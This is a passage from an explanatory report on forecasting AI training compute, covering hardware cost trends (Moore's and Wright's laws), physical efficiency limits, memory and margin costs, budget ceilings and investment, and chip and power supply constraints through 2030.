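Two standard models treat production differently. Moore's law, in its general form, has cost falling by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, has cost falling by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles. In symbols, where *t* is time and *x* is cumulative production:

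Moore's law: cost = A × e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = B × x^(−w)

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested these and several other models on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. For each year in a technology's record, it fitted the models to the data from before that year and compared their forecasts with later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A model that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast badly, because the data could not separate the effect of production from that of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) similarly reports that when one law produces a large error, the other usually does too, in the same direction.

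The two laws perform so similarly because production itself tends to grow exponentially. Suppose cumulative production grows at a constant rate *g*, so that x = C × e^(gt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives:

cost = B × C^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

The first two terms are constants, so this is Moore's law with *m* = *wg*. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that *m* = *wg* held closely across the technologies.

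The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law matters when production stops growing exponentially. Suppose cumulative production of AI chips has been doubling every year while computation per dollar has risen by 40% a year. Both laws fit this history perfectly. If annual production then stays constant for ten years, cumulative production rises only sixfold. Over that decade, computation per dollar would rise 29-fold under Moore's law but only 2.4-fold under Wright's law.

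That example probably exaggerates the danger. AI chips share factories and manufacturing processes with chips for phones and other computers, and cumulative production of all these chips grows more steadily than the total for AI chips alone. But nobody knows which total to use, and the historical data are little help because few of the 62 technologies had a large fall in annual production.

### The long record and the effort behind it

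*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) traces the cost of computation from hand arithmetic in 1850 to the personal computers of 2006. After adjusting for inflation, the cost fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Nearly all the decline came after the mid-1940s. Before then, the productivity of computing had grown by about 3% a year, which was probably close to the average for the economy.

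Nordhaus estimates that the cost per computation fell at a logarithmic rate of 37% a year between 1945 and 1980 and 64% a year after 1980. A dollar therefore bought about 45% more computation each year in the earlier period and about 90% more in the later one. A forecaster has to convert the logarithmic rates this way before comparing them with the rates for GPUs.

The pace also varied by decade. After the same conversion, growth was about 24% a year in the decade from 1975 and about 110% in the decade from 1985. Nordhaus could not determine the timing or cause of the earlier slowdown. His figures cover general-purpose computers and include running costs, so their level is a poor guide to AI chips. But they make a complete halt to progress look unlikely, and they show that growth has run at half the usual rate for a decade before.

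Progress has also required more and more work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, an increase of between 6% and 7% a year over about 45 years. They conclude that research productivity has fallen sharply, and that growing effort has made up for it.

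This weakens the idea that chips improve just because time passes. Companies can afford to keep expanding research while sales are growing, as they are in the AI boom. If sales stopped growing for long, research would probably stop growing too, and progress would slow even if physical limits were still far off. Wright's law supports the same caution for a different reason.

### How much room physics leaves

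Almost all current processors use a type of transistor circuit called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor). Ho and colleagues estimated how energy-efficient such circuits could become. A processor uses energy mainly to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them, so they add the two:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

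A wire's capacitance, the amount of charge it stores at a given voltage, has hardly changed per metre in the last two decades, so most of the possible energy savings in wires come from shorter wires and lower voltages. Physics sets a minimum energy per switch, and a practical device needs considerably more to work reliably.

They gave each quantity a range, drew values at random many times and obtained a distribution of possible limits. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule in 4-bit arithmetic, which they convert to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ in 16-bit. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement. One standard deviation is about a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range from roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

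How soon chips reach the limit depends on how fast their energy efficiency improves. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for GPUs in 32-bit arithmetic. At that pace, a 200-fold gain over the H100, which appeared in 2022, would take until about 2043. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the 16-bit speed per watt of the fastest Nvidia GPUs grew by 55% a year. At that rate, the same gain would take until about 2034. The later date seems more likely, because the faster rate includes the one-time gain from tensor cores.

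Computation would keep getting cheaper for a while after chips reached the energy limit, because electricity is a small part of the cost. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity it uses over five years at about $3,000. If chips became free but no more efficient, the same money would buy 11 times as much computation. If they also became 200 times as efficient, it would buy about 2,300 times as much, and then progress would stop unless electricity became cheaper. At 1.4x a year from 2023, computation per dollar would reach that ceiling around 2046, so a ten-year projection stays well below it.

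The estimate applies only to conventional digital chips. Ho and colleagues exclude optical and analogue computing, chips that recover the energy stored in their circuits, and designs that do arithmetic inside the memory. Any of these could raise the limit, but forecasters have no price trend to extrapolate for them.

Transistor size may limit progress sooner. Existing estimates imply that the smallest workable transistor is 2.5 to 15 nanometres wide, while the spacing between transistor gates (the parts that switch the current) is about 48 nanometres in a recent manufacturing process. Physics therefore seems to allow at least a tenfold increase in density. But an industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projects that the spacing will fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank equally in both directions, density would rise by just 60%, whereas 15 years of growth at 1.4x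 would require a 155-fold gain in computation per dollar. Stacking transistors in layers could increase density further, and the roadmap may underestimate future shrinkage, as Ho and colleagues suspect. Still, most of the gain would have to come from sources other than smaller transistors.

### Memory costs

Memory already accounts for most of what an AI chip costs to make. Training constantly moves numbers between the processor and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside it. Epoch AI estimated the component costs of AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon:

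| Component | Share of cost, early 2024 | Share of cost, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Logic dies, which do the arithmetic | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

Memory's share of component costs in late 2025 could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if the errors in the component estimates all push it in the same direction. Even at the low end, cheaper logic alone would no longer lower the cost of a chip much. Halving the cost of logic would cut total component costs by less than 7%. If every component except memory were free, the same money would pay for the parts of only 1.6 times as many chips.

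GPU memory has long improved more slowly than processing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, per dollar of GPU price, memory capacity grew by 9% a year, memory bandwidth by about 8% and 16-bit speed by 40.8%. At those rates, the same money would buy 31 times the speed after ten years but only about twice the bandwidth. Unless developers find ways to train with less memory traffic, utilisation will fall.

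Counterpoint Research's *Memory Prices Surge Up to 90% From Q4 2025* (2026) reports that memory prices rose by 80% to 90% in one quarter. Makers of DRAM, the main type of computer memory and the type used in HBM, were already earning operating margins of around 60% at the end of 2025. At that margin, a company could halve its prices and still keep a fifth of its revenue as profit. Physical limits can't explain prices so far above cost, and competition or new factories could bring them down.

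Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis' estimate that memory's share of capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies would rise from about 8% in 2024 to 30% in 2026. The article adds that several new memory factories will not produce much before 2027 or 2028. Until then, AI developers will pay shortage prices for memory regardless of technical progress.

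### Seller margins

Competition could also lower the price by reducing the seller's margin. Buyers spent about $196 billion in 2025 on the chips in Epoch AI's sales series, and Epoch separately estimates component spending that year at $52 billion. This suggests that components make up about 27% of the price, though the comparison is rough because the two series cover slightly different chips and companies buy components before they sell the finished product. The rest of the price covers design, software, testing, assembly and profit.

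If competition cut the average price from nearly four times the component cost to twice that cost, a dollar would buy 1.9 times as much computation. That gain would equal about two years of growth at 1.4x per year, but it could happen only once. The low cost of Google's in-house TPUs makes a reduction of this size plausible.

Competition has been slow to bring margins down. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best GPU of 2025 was 12% faster than Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic, but they did not expect the narrowing gap to threaten Nvidia's position, partly because so much AI software works best on its chips. A forecast can include a fall in margins as one scenario but should not depend on it.

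The margin also determines how much a memory shortage affects buyers. If memory is 63% of component costs and components are 27% of the price, memory is about 17% of what a buyer pays. Doubling the cost of memory would add about 17% to the price if the seller passed on exactly the extra cost. Tom's Hardware reports a similar forecast from SemiAnalysis, that prices for Nvidia's B200 would rise by up to 20% during 2026. A 17% increase would cancel about half a year of progress at 1.4x a year but, like a temporary rise in rents, need not change the long-run growth rate.

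### Choosing a rate and a range

For a constant growth rate *r*, the time until the same money buys ten times as much computation is:

years = ln 10 ÷ ln (1 + r)

The table applies three rates to a $1 billion hardware budget. It starts from the earlier estimate that in late 2025 this sum bought enough chips to perform about 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a 100-day run at 40% utilisation. The budget is constant after inflation, and the run length and utilisation do not change.

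| Growth per year | Years to a tenfold gain | Gain after ten years | Training compute in late 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 5.8 | 54-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 37% | 7.3 | 23-fold | 7.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 20% | 12.6 | 6-fold | 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The top row assumes that the fast growth of 2023 to 2025 continues. That would probably require another gain on the scale of tensor cores, or a large fall in margins. The middle row is close to the long-run record for Nvidia's best chips and is a sensible central case. The bottom row assumes a decade in which the one-time gains run out and memory improves slowly. Its rate is slightly below 24%, which is both the rate that remains after removing the gain from 16-bit circuits and tensor cores and the rate in Nordhaus's slowest postwar decade.

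The range of 1.3x to 1.5x a year in the previous section is wide enough for a forecast of about five years. Over ten years, the lower end should drop to about 1.2x, because the known limits mostly point towards slower growth. For a forecast of a year or two, the specifications and prices of the next hardware are a better guide than any trend, since most of the improvement comes with new generations of chips.

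The rate does not have to stay constant. A forecaster who expects the easy gains to run out could use 40% a year for five years and 20% for the next five. That gives a 13-fold gain over the decade, compared with 29-fold if growth stayed at 40%.

Past forecasts of other technologies suggest how large the errors can be. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to project the cost of solar electricity. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents for 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error was thus about a factor of two after 11 years and five after 21. The ten-year range in the table extends from about a quarter of the central case to a little over twice it, which is reasonable for a forecast meant to cover more than the expected error.

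The growth rate should also be consistent with the spending forecast. A rate near 40% is easier to defend if AI budgets keep rising quickly, because chipmakers can then pay for more research and learn from higher production. A scenario with flat spending should use a rate closer to 20%, since assuming 40% would mean relying entirely on Moore's law in the one situation where Wright's law gives a very different answer.

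## Estimating the budget and where it stops growing

Falling hardware prices account for growth of about 1.4x a year in training compute, and most of the rest has come from bigger budgets. To project those budgets, a forecaster needs their current size, their past growth rate, and an estimate of where they will level off. The last is the hardest to get because AI spending has not yet reached a measurable ceiling.

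### The record since 2016

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of training 41 models published between late 2015 and the end of 2023. Each was among the ten models with the most training compute when it came out. The amortised cost of the final training run, including energy, grew by 2.4x a year (90% confidence interval 2.0x to 2.9x), so it doubled about every nine months.

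They built up each estimate from the price of the chips. Multiplying that price by about 1.64 covers the rest of the server, and multiplying again by 1.23 covers the network between servers, so a $30,000 chip stands for about $60,000 of equipment. They then reduced the hardware's value by 28% for each year since its release, because newer chips make older ones worth less. Finally, they charged the run for the value that the hardware lost while the run occupied it:

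amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × 0.32 × chip-hours ÷ 8,760

Here 0.32 is the same annual loss expressed as a continuous rate, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. By this formula, a 100-day run on $1 billion of new hardware costs about $88 million. The simpler method, in which the hardware loses value evenly over four years, gives $68 million.

When Cottier and colleagues used historical rental prices instead, the costs roughly doubled but the growth rate hardly changed, at 2.5x a year. Leaving out models trained on Google's TPUs, whose cost they had to estimate, raised the rate to about 3x. The growth rate is therefore more certain than the cost of any single model.

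On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost of a final run, other server parts 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%. These percentages exclude salaries and experiments, but for four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, the study also estimated the cost of the whole development process. Hardware then made up 47% to 64% of the total, research staff (including their equity) 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%. GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million, while the hardware cost of its whole development was about $90 million. Neither figure includes data-centre buildings or the purchase of training data.

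The hardware budget is much larger than either. OpenAI needed about $800 million of hardware to train GPT-4, 20 times the amortised cost of the run. Across 40 estimates, this up-front cost grew by 2.5x a year (2.1x to 3.0x), which matches the earlier estimate for hardware budgets.

That agreement is questionable because training runs have become longer. Up-front cost should therefore have grown more slowly than amortised cost, at about 2x a year by the study's arithmetic. Cottier and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to differences between the models in each sample. *AI in 2030*, the report from Epoch AI, gives a rate of only 1.9x a year for the hardware in AI clusters. A fair range for past growth in hardware budgets is therefore 1.9x to 2.5x a year.

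### One run, one developer and the whole industry

News reports about AI spending mix amounts that differ more than a thousandfold.

| What the money pays for | Approximate amount in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The largest training run, amortised | $0.7 billion |
| The training system for that run, up front | $25 billion |
| OpenAI's compute for the year | $50 billion |
| Capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | $720–740 billion |
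| AI capital expenditure worldwide, annualised | nearly $1 trillion |

The first two amounts are extrapolations. If the costs of GPT-4 had kept growing at the rates above from March 2023 until mid-2026, the largest run would have an amortised cost of about $0.7 billion and use about $16 billion of hardware. The hardware also needs a building and a power supply. Google reported that 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking and 35% to data centres. With the same split, $16 billion of hardware would bring the total to about $25 billion.

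The best figures for a developer's yearly spending on compute come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

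*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles large technology companies' forecasts of their 2026 capital expenditure. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Their combined spending in the third quarter exceeded $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for instance, accounted for only about 65% of the company's capital expenditure in that quarter.

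The worldwide figure, an estimate by Epoch AI, covers AI chips and data centres at all companies. It equals almost 1% of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year), or 3% of US GDP.

Adding these amounts would count some spending twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, and their bills pay for equipment already included in the capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. In the table, the amortised cost of the largest run is only about 1.5% of OpenAI's yearly compute bill. A developer can therefore increase its training compute for a while by moving chips from other work, even if its total budget stops growing. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that such shifts could keep training compute growing by 5x a year for another one or two years.

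### A ceiling set as a share of GDP

The simplest way to set a budget ceiling is to assume nobody will spend more than a certain share of national income on AI training. Ajeya Cotra did this in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report on when AI might transform the economy. She assumed the cost of the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a cap of 1% of the largest national economy's GDP. For the United States, 1% is now about $300 billion, so on her path spending would reach the cap in the early 2040s.

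Amortised cost is the closest match to what Cotra projected. Extending Cottier and colleagues' trend from GPT-4 puts it at about $300 million in mid-2025, less than a third of her figure. But her projection doubles every two years, which is growth of only 1.4x a year, while actual costs have been growing by 2.4x a year. If that continues, costs will overtake her projection around 2028 and reach $300 billion around 2033, about eight years earlier than she projected.

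The same 1% cap takes effect about four years sooner if it applies to the money a developer has to raise up front rather than to the amortised cost. The hardware budget for the largest run, starting from GPT-4's $800 million and growing by 2.5x a year, would reach $300 billion in late 2029.

Past projects give only rough support for a cap near 1%. NASA's budget was about 0.7% of US GDP at the height of the Apollo programme in the mid-1960s, and investment in British railways reached several per cent of national output in the late 1840s. Apollo is more like a single training system, because one organisation spent the money on one goal. The railways are more like the AI industry as a whole, because many companies built them for customers they expected to have later. On these precedents, a single system could cost around $200 billion, and total AI spending could still grow severalfold.

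The date when budgets reach the cap depends more on the growth rate than on the exact cap. At 2.5x a year, budgets double in about nine months, so raising the cap from 1% to 2% of GDP delays that date by only about nine months. System costs would rise from $25 billion to $300 billion in 2.7 years at 2.5x a year and in 3.9 years at 1.9x.

A GDP cap does not explain why spending would stop there. Investors' own finances, rather than GDP, determine how many chips they buy: how much money they have or can borrow, and how much they expect to earn.

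### What revenue and borrowing can pay for

The large technology companies have so far paid for most of the expansion with cash from their operations, and in 2026 they used almost all of it. According to a Turkish news report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta generated $498 billion from their operations in the first nine months of the year and spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment. A year earlier, the cash had exceeded the spending by $144 billion. Cash from operations grew by 24% over the year, while spending grew by 93%.

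Fitzgerald's figures show the same squeeze. The four companies' free cash flow (operating cash minus capital expenditure) fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion over the latest twelve months. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. To make up the difference, Google sold $28.7 billion of new debt and $12.4 billion of new shares in three months, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. Investors reacted badly to the results, although weak profits also contributed to the fall in the share price.

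Spending will probably still rise in 2027. Fitzgerald considers a combined $1 trillion likely, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America forecast of up to $1.16 trillion. Spending that much would leave the companies about $163 billion short. Much of this money is already committed. Google alone reported $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, though the payments extend over several years and also cover energy and inventory.

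At the rate of the first nine months, the four companies' operations generate about $660 billion a year. If this keeps growing by 24% a year and the companies also raise $400 billion a year from outside, they could spend roughly $2 trillion in 2030. Their spending would then grow by about 1.3x a year from 2026, compared with about 1.7x a year recently. The $400 billion is the amount by which Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow in 2027, according to LaC News24.

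Accounting practice may make companies' finances look better than they are. Google spreads the cost of its servers over six years, which deducts about 17% of their price from profits each year. Epoch AI's *GATE* model assumes that computing hardware loses 30% of its value each year through wear and obsolescence. If that is closer to the truth, $100 billion of new servers loses $30 billion of value in the first year, while the accounts show a cost of about $17 billion.

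### Whether growing revenue can raise the ceiling

The case for a nearby ceiling rests largely on these cash flows. Investors have also become more cautious. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) describes a worldwide sell-off of AI shares as investors began to doubt that data centres would earn enough soon enough. Some cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. If lenders and shareholders stop covering the gap, spending can grow only as fast as cash from operations.

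The counterargument is that AI now brings in a lot of cash, so the limit on spending rises with sales. The best evidence is Anthropic's accounts, which the company published in October 2026 in its prospectus for selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, about 14 times as much as in the same period of 2025. In the second quarter, revenue rose 1,368% from a year earlier, while spending on compute and infrastructure rose 300%. The company made its first operating profit that quarter, of nearly $1 billion.

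Headlines about the prospectus also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, which has little bearing on how much compute Anthropic can afford. About $72 billion of it came from an accounting rule for loans that investors can exchange for shares. These loans became more valuable to their holders as Anthropic's value rose, and the company had to record the increase as a loss.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, so customers must have paid for most of its computing so far. The accounts therefore give little support to some observers' worry that the growth is circular, with Amazon and Google investing money in Anthropic that it then spends on their cloud services.

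Anthropic's future commitments are a more serious concern. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts its commitments at $441 billion, while Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two presumably count different obligations. Spread evenly over ten years, the lower total would be $44 billion a year, a little more than Anthropic now pays for compute, and the higher total would be about twice what it now pays. Anthropic can afford either if its revenue keeps growing quickly, but either could ruin the company if it doesn't. Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed in the third quarter but expects that it has since picked up.

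Less is known about OpenAI's finances, because the company has postponed its share listing to 2027. Its $50 billion compute bill is more than Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue of about $46 billion, so OpenAI needs either much higher revenue than that or continued support from investors. Epoch AI found that leading AI developers' revenue had grown 2x to 3x a year up to 2025, fast enough to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

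On present evidence, revenue is growing fast enough to raise the limit on spending for the developers with the best-selling models. It is not yet growing fast enough to do so for the companies that build most of the data centres, whose spending is growing about four times as fast as their cash. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, but the company's capital expenditure that quarter was $51.4 billion.

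### What the expected returns would justify

*GATE* estimates how much AI investment would be worthwhile if money were available, which gives a very different answer. In the model, more computation allows AI to perform a larger share of the economy's tasks, which increases output and leaves more to invest. An imaginary planner chooses each year's investment to maximise the value of the world's present and future consumption.

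The planner's best choice for 2025 is to invest $25 trillion, or 24% of gross world product. Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the figure is so high because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would produce much of that value. Even an enormous investment can pay for itself by making that AI available sooner.

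They tested two changes that might lower the figure. Assuming that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research barely reduced the initial investment. The second change made investors unsure of success, with a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together, the changes reduced investment to about 15% of world product, still about 15 times what the world now spends.

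Potlogea and Ho consider the model's forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they admit they cannot fully explain why actual investment is so much lower than the optimum. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or may know something the model leaves out, such as the cost of the robots needed for physical work. Potlogea and Ho still see the results as some evidence that current investment is too low. Another article from Epoch AI describes the $25 trillion figure as dubious.

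The planner also has a different aim from a real investor, because it counts everyone's gains, while a company can count only what it earns. Suppose an investment would bring full automation one year closer, and that this is worth $50 trillion. An investor certain of success and able to keep all the proceeds could justify spending almost $50 trillion. A company with a 10% chance of success that would keep 10% of the proceeds could justify only $500 billion. Since nobody knows either percentage, this kind of calculation can show that today's spending might be reasonable, but it is a poor way to set a ceiling.

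### Why each further unit of compute costs more

Even with its huge prize, *GATE* does not have the planner buy everything at once, because the model includes adjustment costs. These are the extra costs of expanding quickly, when chip factories are full and suppliers cannot keep up. Let *Q* be the existing stock of compute, *H* the amount of compute that a dollar buys at the normal price, and *g* the compute added in a year as a fraction of the stock. In this notation, *GATE* gives the cost of the expansion as:

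total cost = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × g)^χ − 1]

The constants *a* and *χ* determine how steeply costs rise. If *χ* were 1, the formula would reduce to the normal price for any quantity. The paper considers values above 2. Differentiating the formula gives the price of the last unit, as a multiple of the normal price:

price of the last unit = (1 + a × g)^(χ − 1)

The table uses illustrative values, *χ* = 3 and *a* = 0.1. They are low enough that tripling the stock in a year, as happened in 2025, raises the average price by only about a fifth.

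| Stock after one year | Average price of new compute | Price of the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as large | 1.2 times normal | 1.4 times normal |
| 11 times as large | 2.3 times normal | 4 times normal |
| 31 times as large | 7 times normal | 16 times normal |

A sudden, large increase in spending would therefore buy much less compute than the same money would at trend prices, so a forecaster should be wary of combining a very high budget with a price taken from the normal trend. GPU rents jumped in early 2026, a mild example of what happens when demand grows faster than supply.

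The formula applies to total world spending. If one developer doubles its purchases while others buy less, the price hardly changes, but a developer that already uses a large share of the world's chips will push up the price it pays.

### Why investors move in steps

Even investors who believe AI might eventually be worth trillions of dollars have good reason not to spend trillions now. Epoch AI argues that they will increase spending in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns from each stage before paying for the next.

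Suppose expanding a $10 billion cluster a thousandfold would cost $10 trillion and have a one-in-four chance of succeeding and earning $20 trillion. The expected income is $5 trillion, so an investor who pays for everything at once loses $5 trillion on average.

Now suppose the investor spends $100 billion, then $1 trillion, then $10 trillion, and after each of the first two stages there is an even chance that the results justify going on. If they do so both times, the final stage succeeds. The chance of success is still one in four, but the investor usually stops before the most expensive stage. The expected cost is:

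$0.1 trillion + (0.5 × $1 trillion) + (0.25 × $10 trillion) = $3.1 trillion

The same expected income of $5 trillion now leaves an average profit of $1.9 trillion. If everything goes well, the staged plan takes longer and costs $11.1 trillion instead of $10 trillion. Investors accept the delay and extra cost in exchange for the chance to stop.

Larger stages have longer delays because they need new power plants and eventually new chip factories before anyone can observe the returns. Investors could move faster if they could reliably predict a larger model's economic value before building it. Epoch AI mentions better benchmarks as one possible way to do this.

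Actual behaviour fits this account fairly well. In early 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, and investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. The large technology companies have raised their spending plans gradually. Their combined forecast for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to as much as $745 billion in July, before Microsoft trimmed its part in October because suppliers delivered late.

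Caution has not slowed OpenAI's spending so far. Its compute spending was growing by about 2.2x a year when Epoch AI made the argument in 2025, and OpenAI plans to triple that spending in 2026. Investing in stages makes a leap to trillions of dollars unlikely, but it allows rapid growth as long as each stage pays off.

### Extending the path to 2030

Growth of 2.45x a year in the cost of the largest training system, close to the top of the historical range, amounts to a sixfold increase every two years:

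cost in year *t* = $25 billion × 6^((t − 2026) ÷ 2)

| Year | Cost of the training system | Share of current US GDP | Comparable spending in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | 0.1% | Half of OpenAI's compute bill |
| 2028 | $150 billion | 0.5% | Meta's or Microsoft's total capital expenditure |
| 2030 | $900 billion | 3% | Nearly all AI capital expenditure worldwide |

A developer could probably find $150 billion in 2028, with difficulty. It would need either a very large parent company willing to put most of its investment into one system, or several years of strong sales and fundraising. Anthropic's share sale, which may be the largest ever, could raise up to $100 billion.

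The step to $900 billion is much harder. If the system lost 30% of its value each year, it would cost its owner about $270 billion a year before electricity. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, a developer would need revenue of about $490 billion a year to support the system. Anthropic would reach that by mid-2030 if its revenue grew by 1.8x a year from the second quarter of 2026. This growth rate is well below its recent one, so future revenue might be enough. But the developer would have to raise most of the $900 billion before the system earned anything, while its competitors were trying to do the same.

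Total AI investment would have to rise too. If it grew by 1.7x a year from 1% of world product in 2026, it would reach about 8% in 2030, before allowing for growth in the economy. Epoch AI concludes that AI would have to start speeding up economic growth dramatically for spending to keep growing at the pace the leading developers need. Without that speedup, a $900 billion system would take up most of a year's worldwide AI investment.

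In its 2025 report, Epoch AI used a slower growth rate for hardware costs and estimated that the largest clusters of 2030 would cost about $200 billion. A $25 billion system growing by 1.9x a year would cost about $330 billion by 2030. A reasonable central forecast is therefore that the cost of the largest system grows by about 2.5x a year until 2028 and reaches a budget ceiling of around $300 billion in 2029 or 2030. The ceiling could be $150 billion or less if investors lose patience. A ceiling near $900 billion would require AI revenue to grow so fast that lenders finance most of the system in advance.

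## Checking the supply of chips, power and buildings

A developer that has raised $300 billion for a training system still needs manufacturers to make the chips, power companies to supply the electricity, and builders to construct the buildings. None of these suppliers can expand quickly, so at first a jump in spending mostly raises prices. An engineering ceiling is a limit on scale that comes from chips, power, construction time or the training process, however much money is available. Lead time is the time between deciding to invest and using the new computing capacity.

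The budget forecast can be turned into a number of chips to check against supply. If the largest system costs $300 billion around the end of 2029, and 65% of that pays for servers and networking, the hardware budget is $195 billion. Analysts count large stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. In late 2025 an average chip cost about $11,000 per H100-equivalent. If that cost falls by a factor of 1.4 each year, it will be about $2,900 after four years, or $5,800 including the servers and network. The budget would then buy about 34 million H100-equivalents.

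Those chips would need roughly 10 gigawatts (GW) of power. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The largest sites are approaching 1 GW, which works out at about 0.65 kilowatts (kW) per H100-equivalent. If chips continue to become 1.28 times as efficient each year, new ones will need about 0.3 kW per H100-equivalent by 2029. The system would have more than 20 times as many H100-equivalents as Colossus 2 and use about ten times the power.

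### Wafers, packaging and memory

Most advanced AI chips come from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures other companies' designs, including Nvidia's. It prints the circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers and cuts each wafer into many dies. In a step called advanced packaging, it then joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which come mainly from the South Korean company SK Hynix. A shortage of wafers, packaging or memory limits the number of finished chips, even if the other two are plentiful.

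In a 2024 study of whether training compute could keep growing by 4x a year until 2030, Epoch AI expected packaging and memory to be the tightest limits. TSMC was raising its packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 a year later, and planned to expand it by a further 60% a year through 2026. Wafers seemed plentiful, because 2 million H100s would take only about 5% of a year's output from the manufacturing process Nvidia used. Epoch AI projected that AI chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year.

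The study then assumed that one developer would hold 10% to 40% of the world's AI chips and use about 80% of its share for training. On that basis, a single run in 2030 could use 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 100 million, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At the prices above, 100 million H100-equivalents and their buildings would cost about $900 billion, so a developer with $300 billion would run out of money well before it reached the limit on chip supply.

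Early results suggest that forecasts of this kind were about right or slightly low. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicted that packaging and memory would limit growth in chip production to 1.65x a year. With better chips, the world's stock of computing power would grow by 2.25x a year, reaching 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and 100 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. In November 2026, its dashboard still showed the computing power of newly sold chips growing by 2.5x a year.

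Both forecasts were less accurate about wafers. Dean thought wafers very unlikely to limit chip production before 2028, but TSMC was already short of them in 2026. TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景* (2026) reports that the company's chairman, C.C. Wei, said the shortage of its most advanced capacity was far larger than outsiders imagined. In October, management said demand for AI chips remained well above what TSMC could supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026).

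TSMC benefits when customers fear a shortage, but its investment supports its claims. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company is spending $60–64 billion on new capacity in 2026 and expects to spend more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. 聯合新聞網 reports that TSMC's capacity for its newest family of processes should more than double in 2027. A second factory in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and another in Tainan in the first half of 2028.

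### The memory makers' warning

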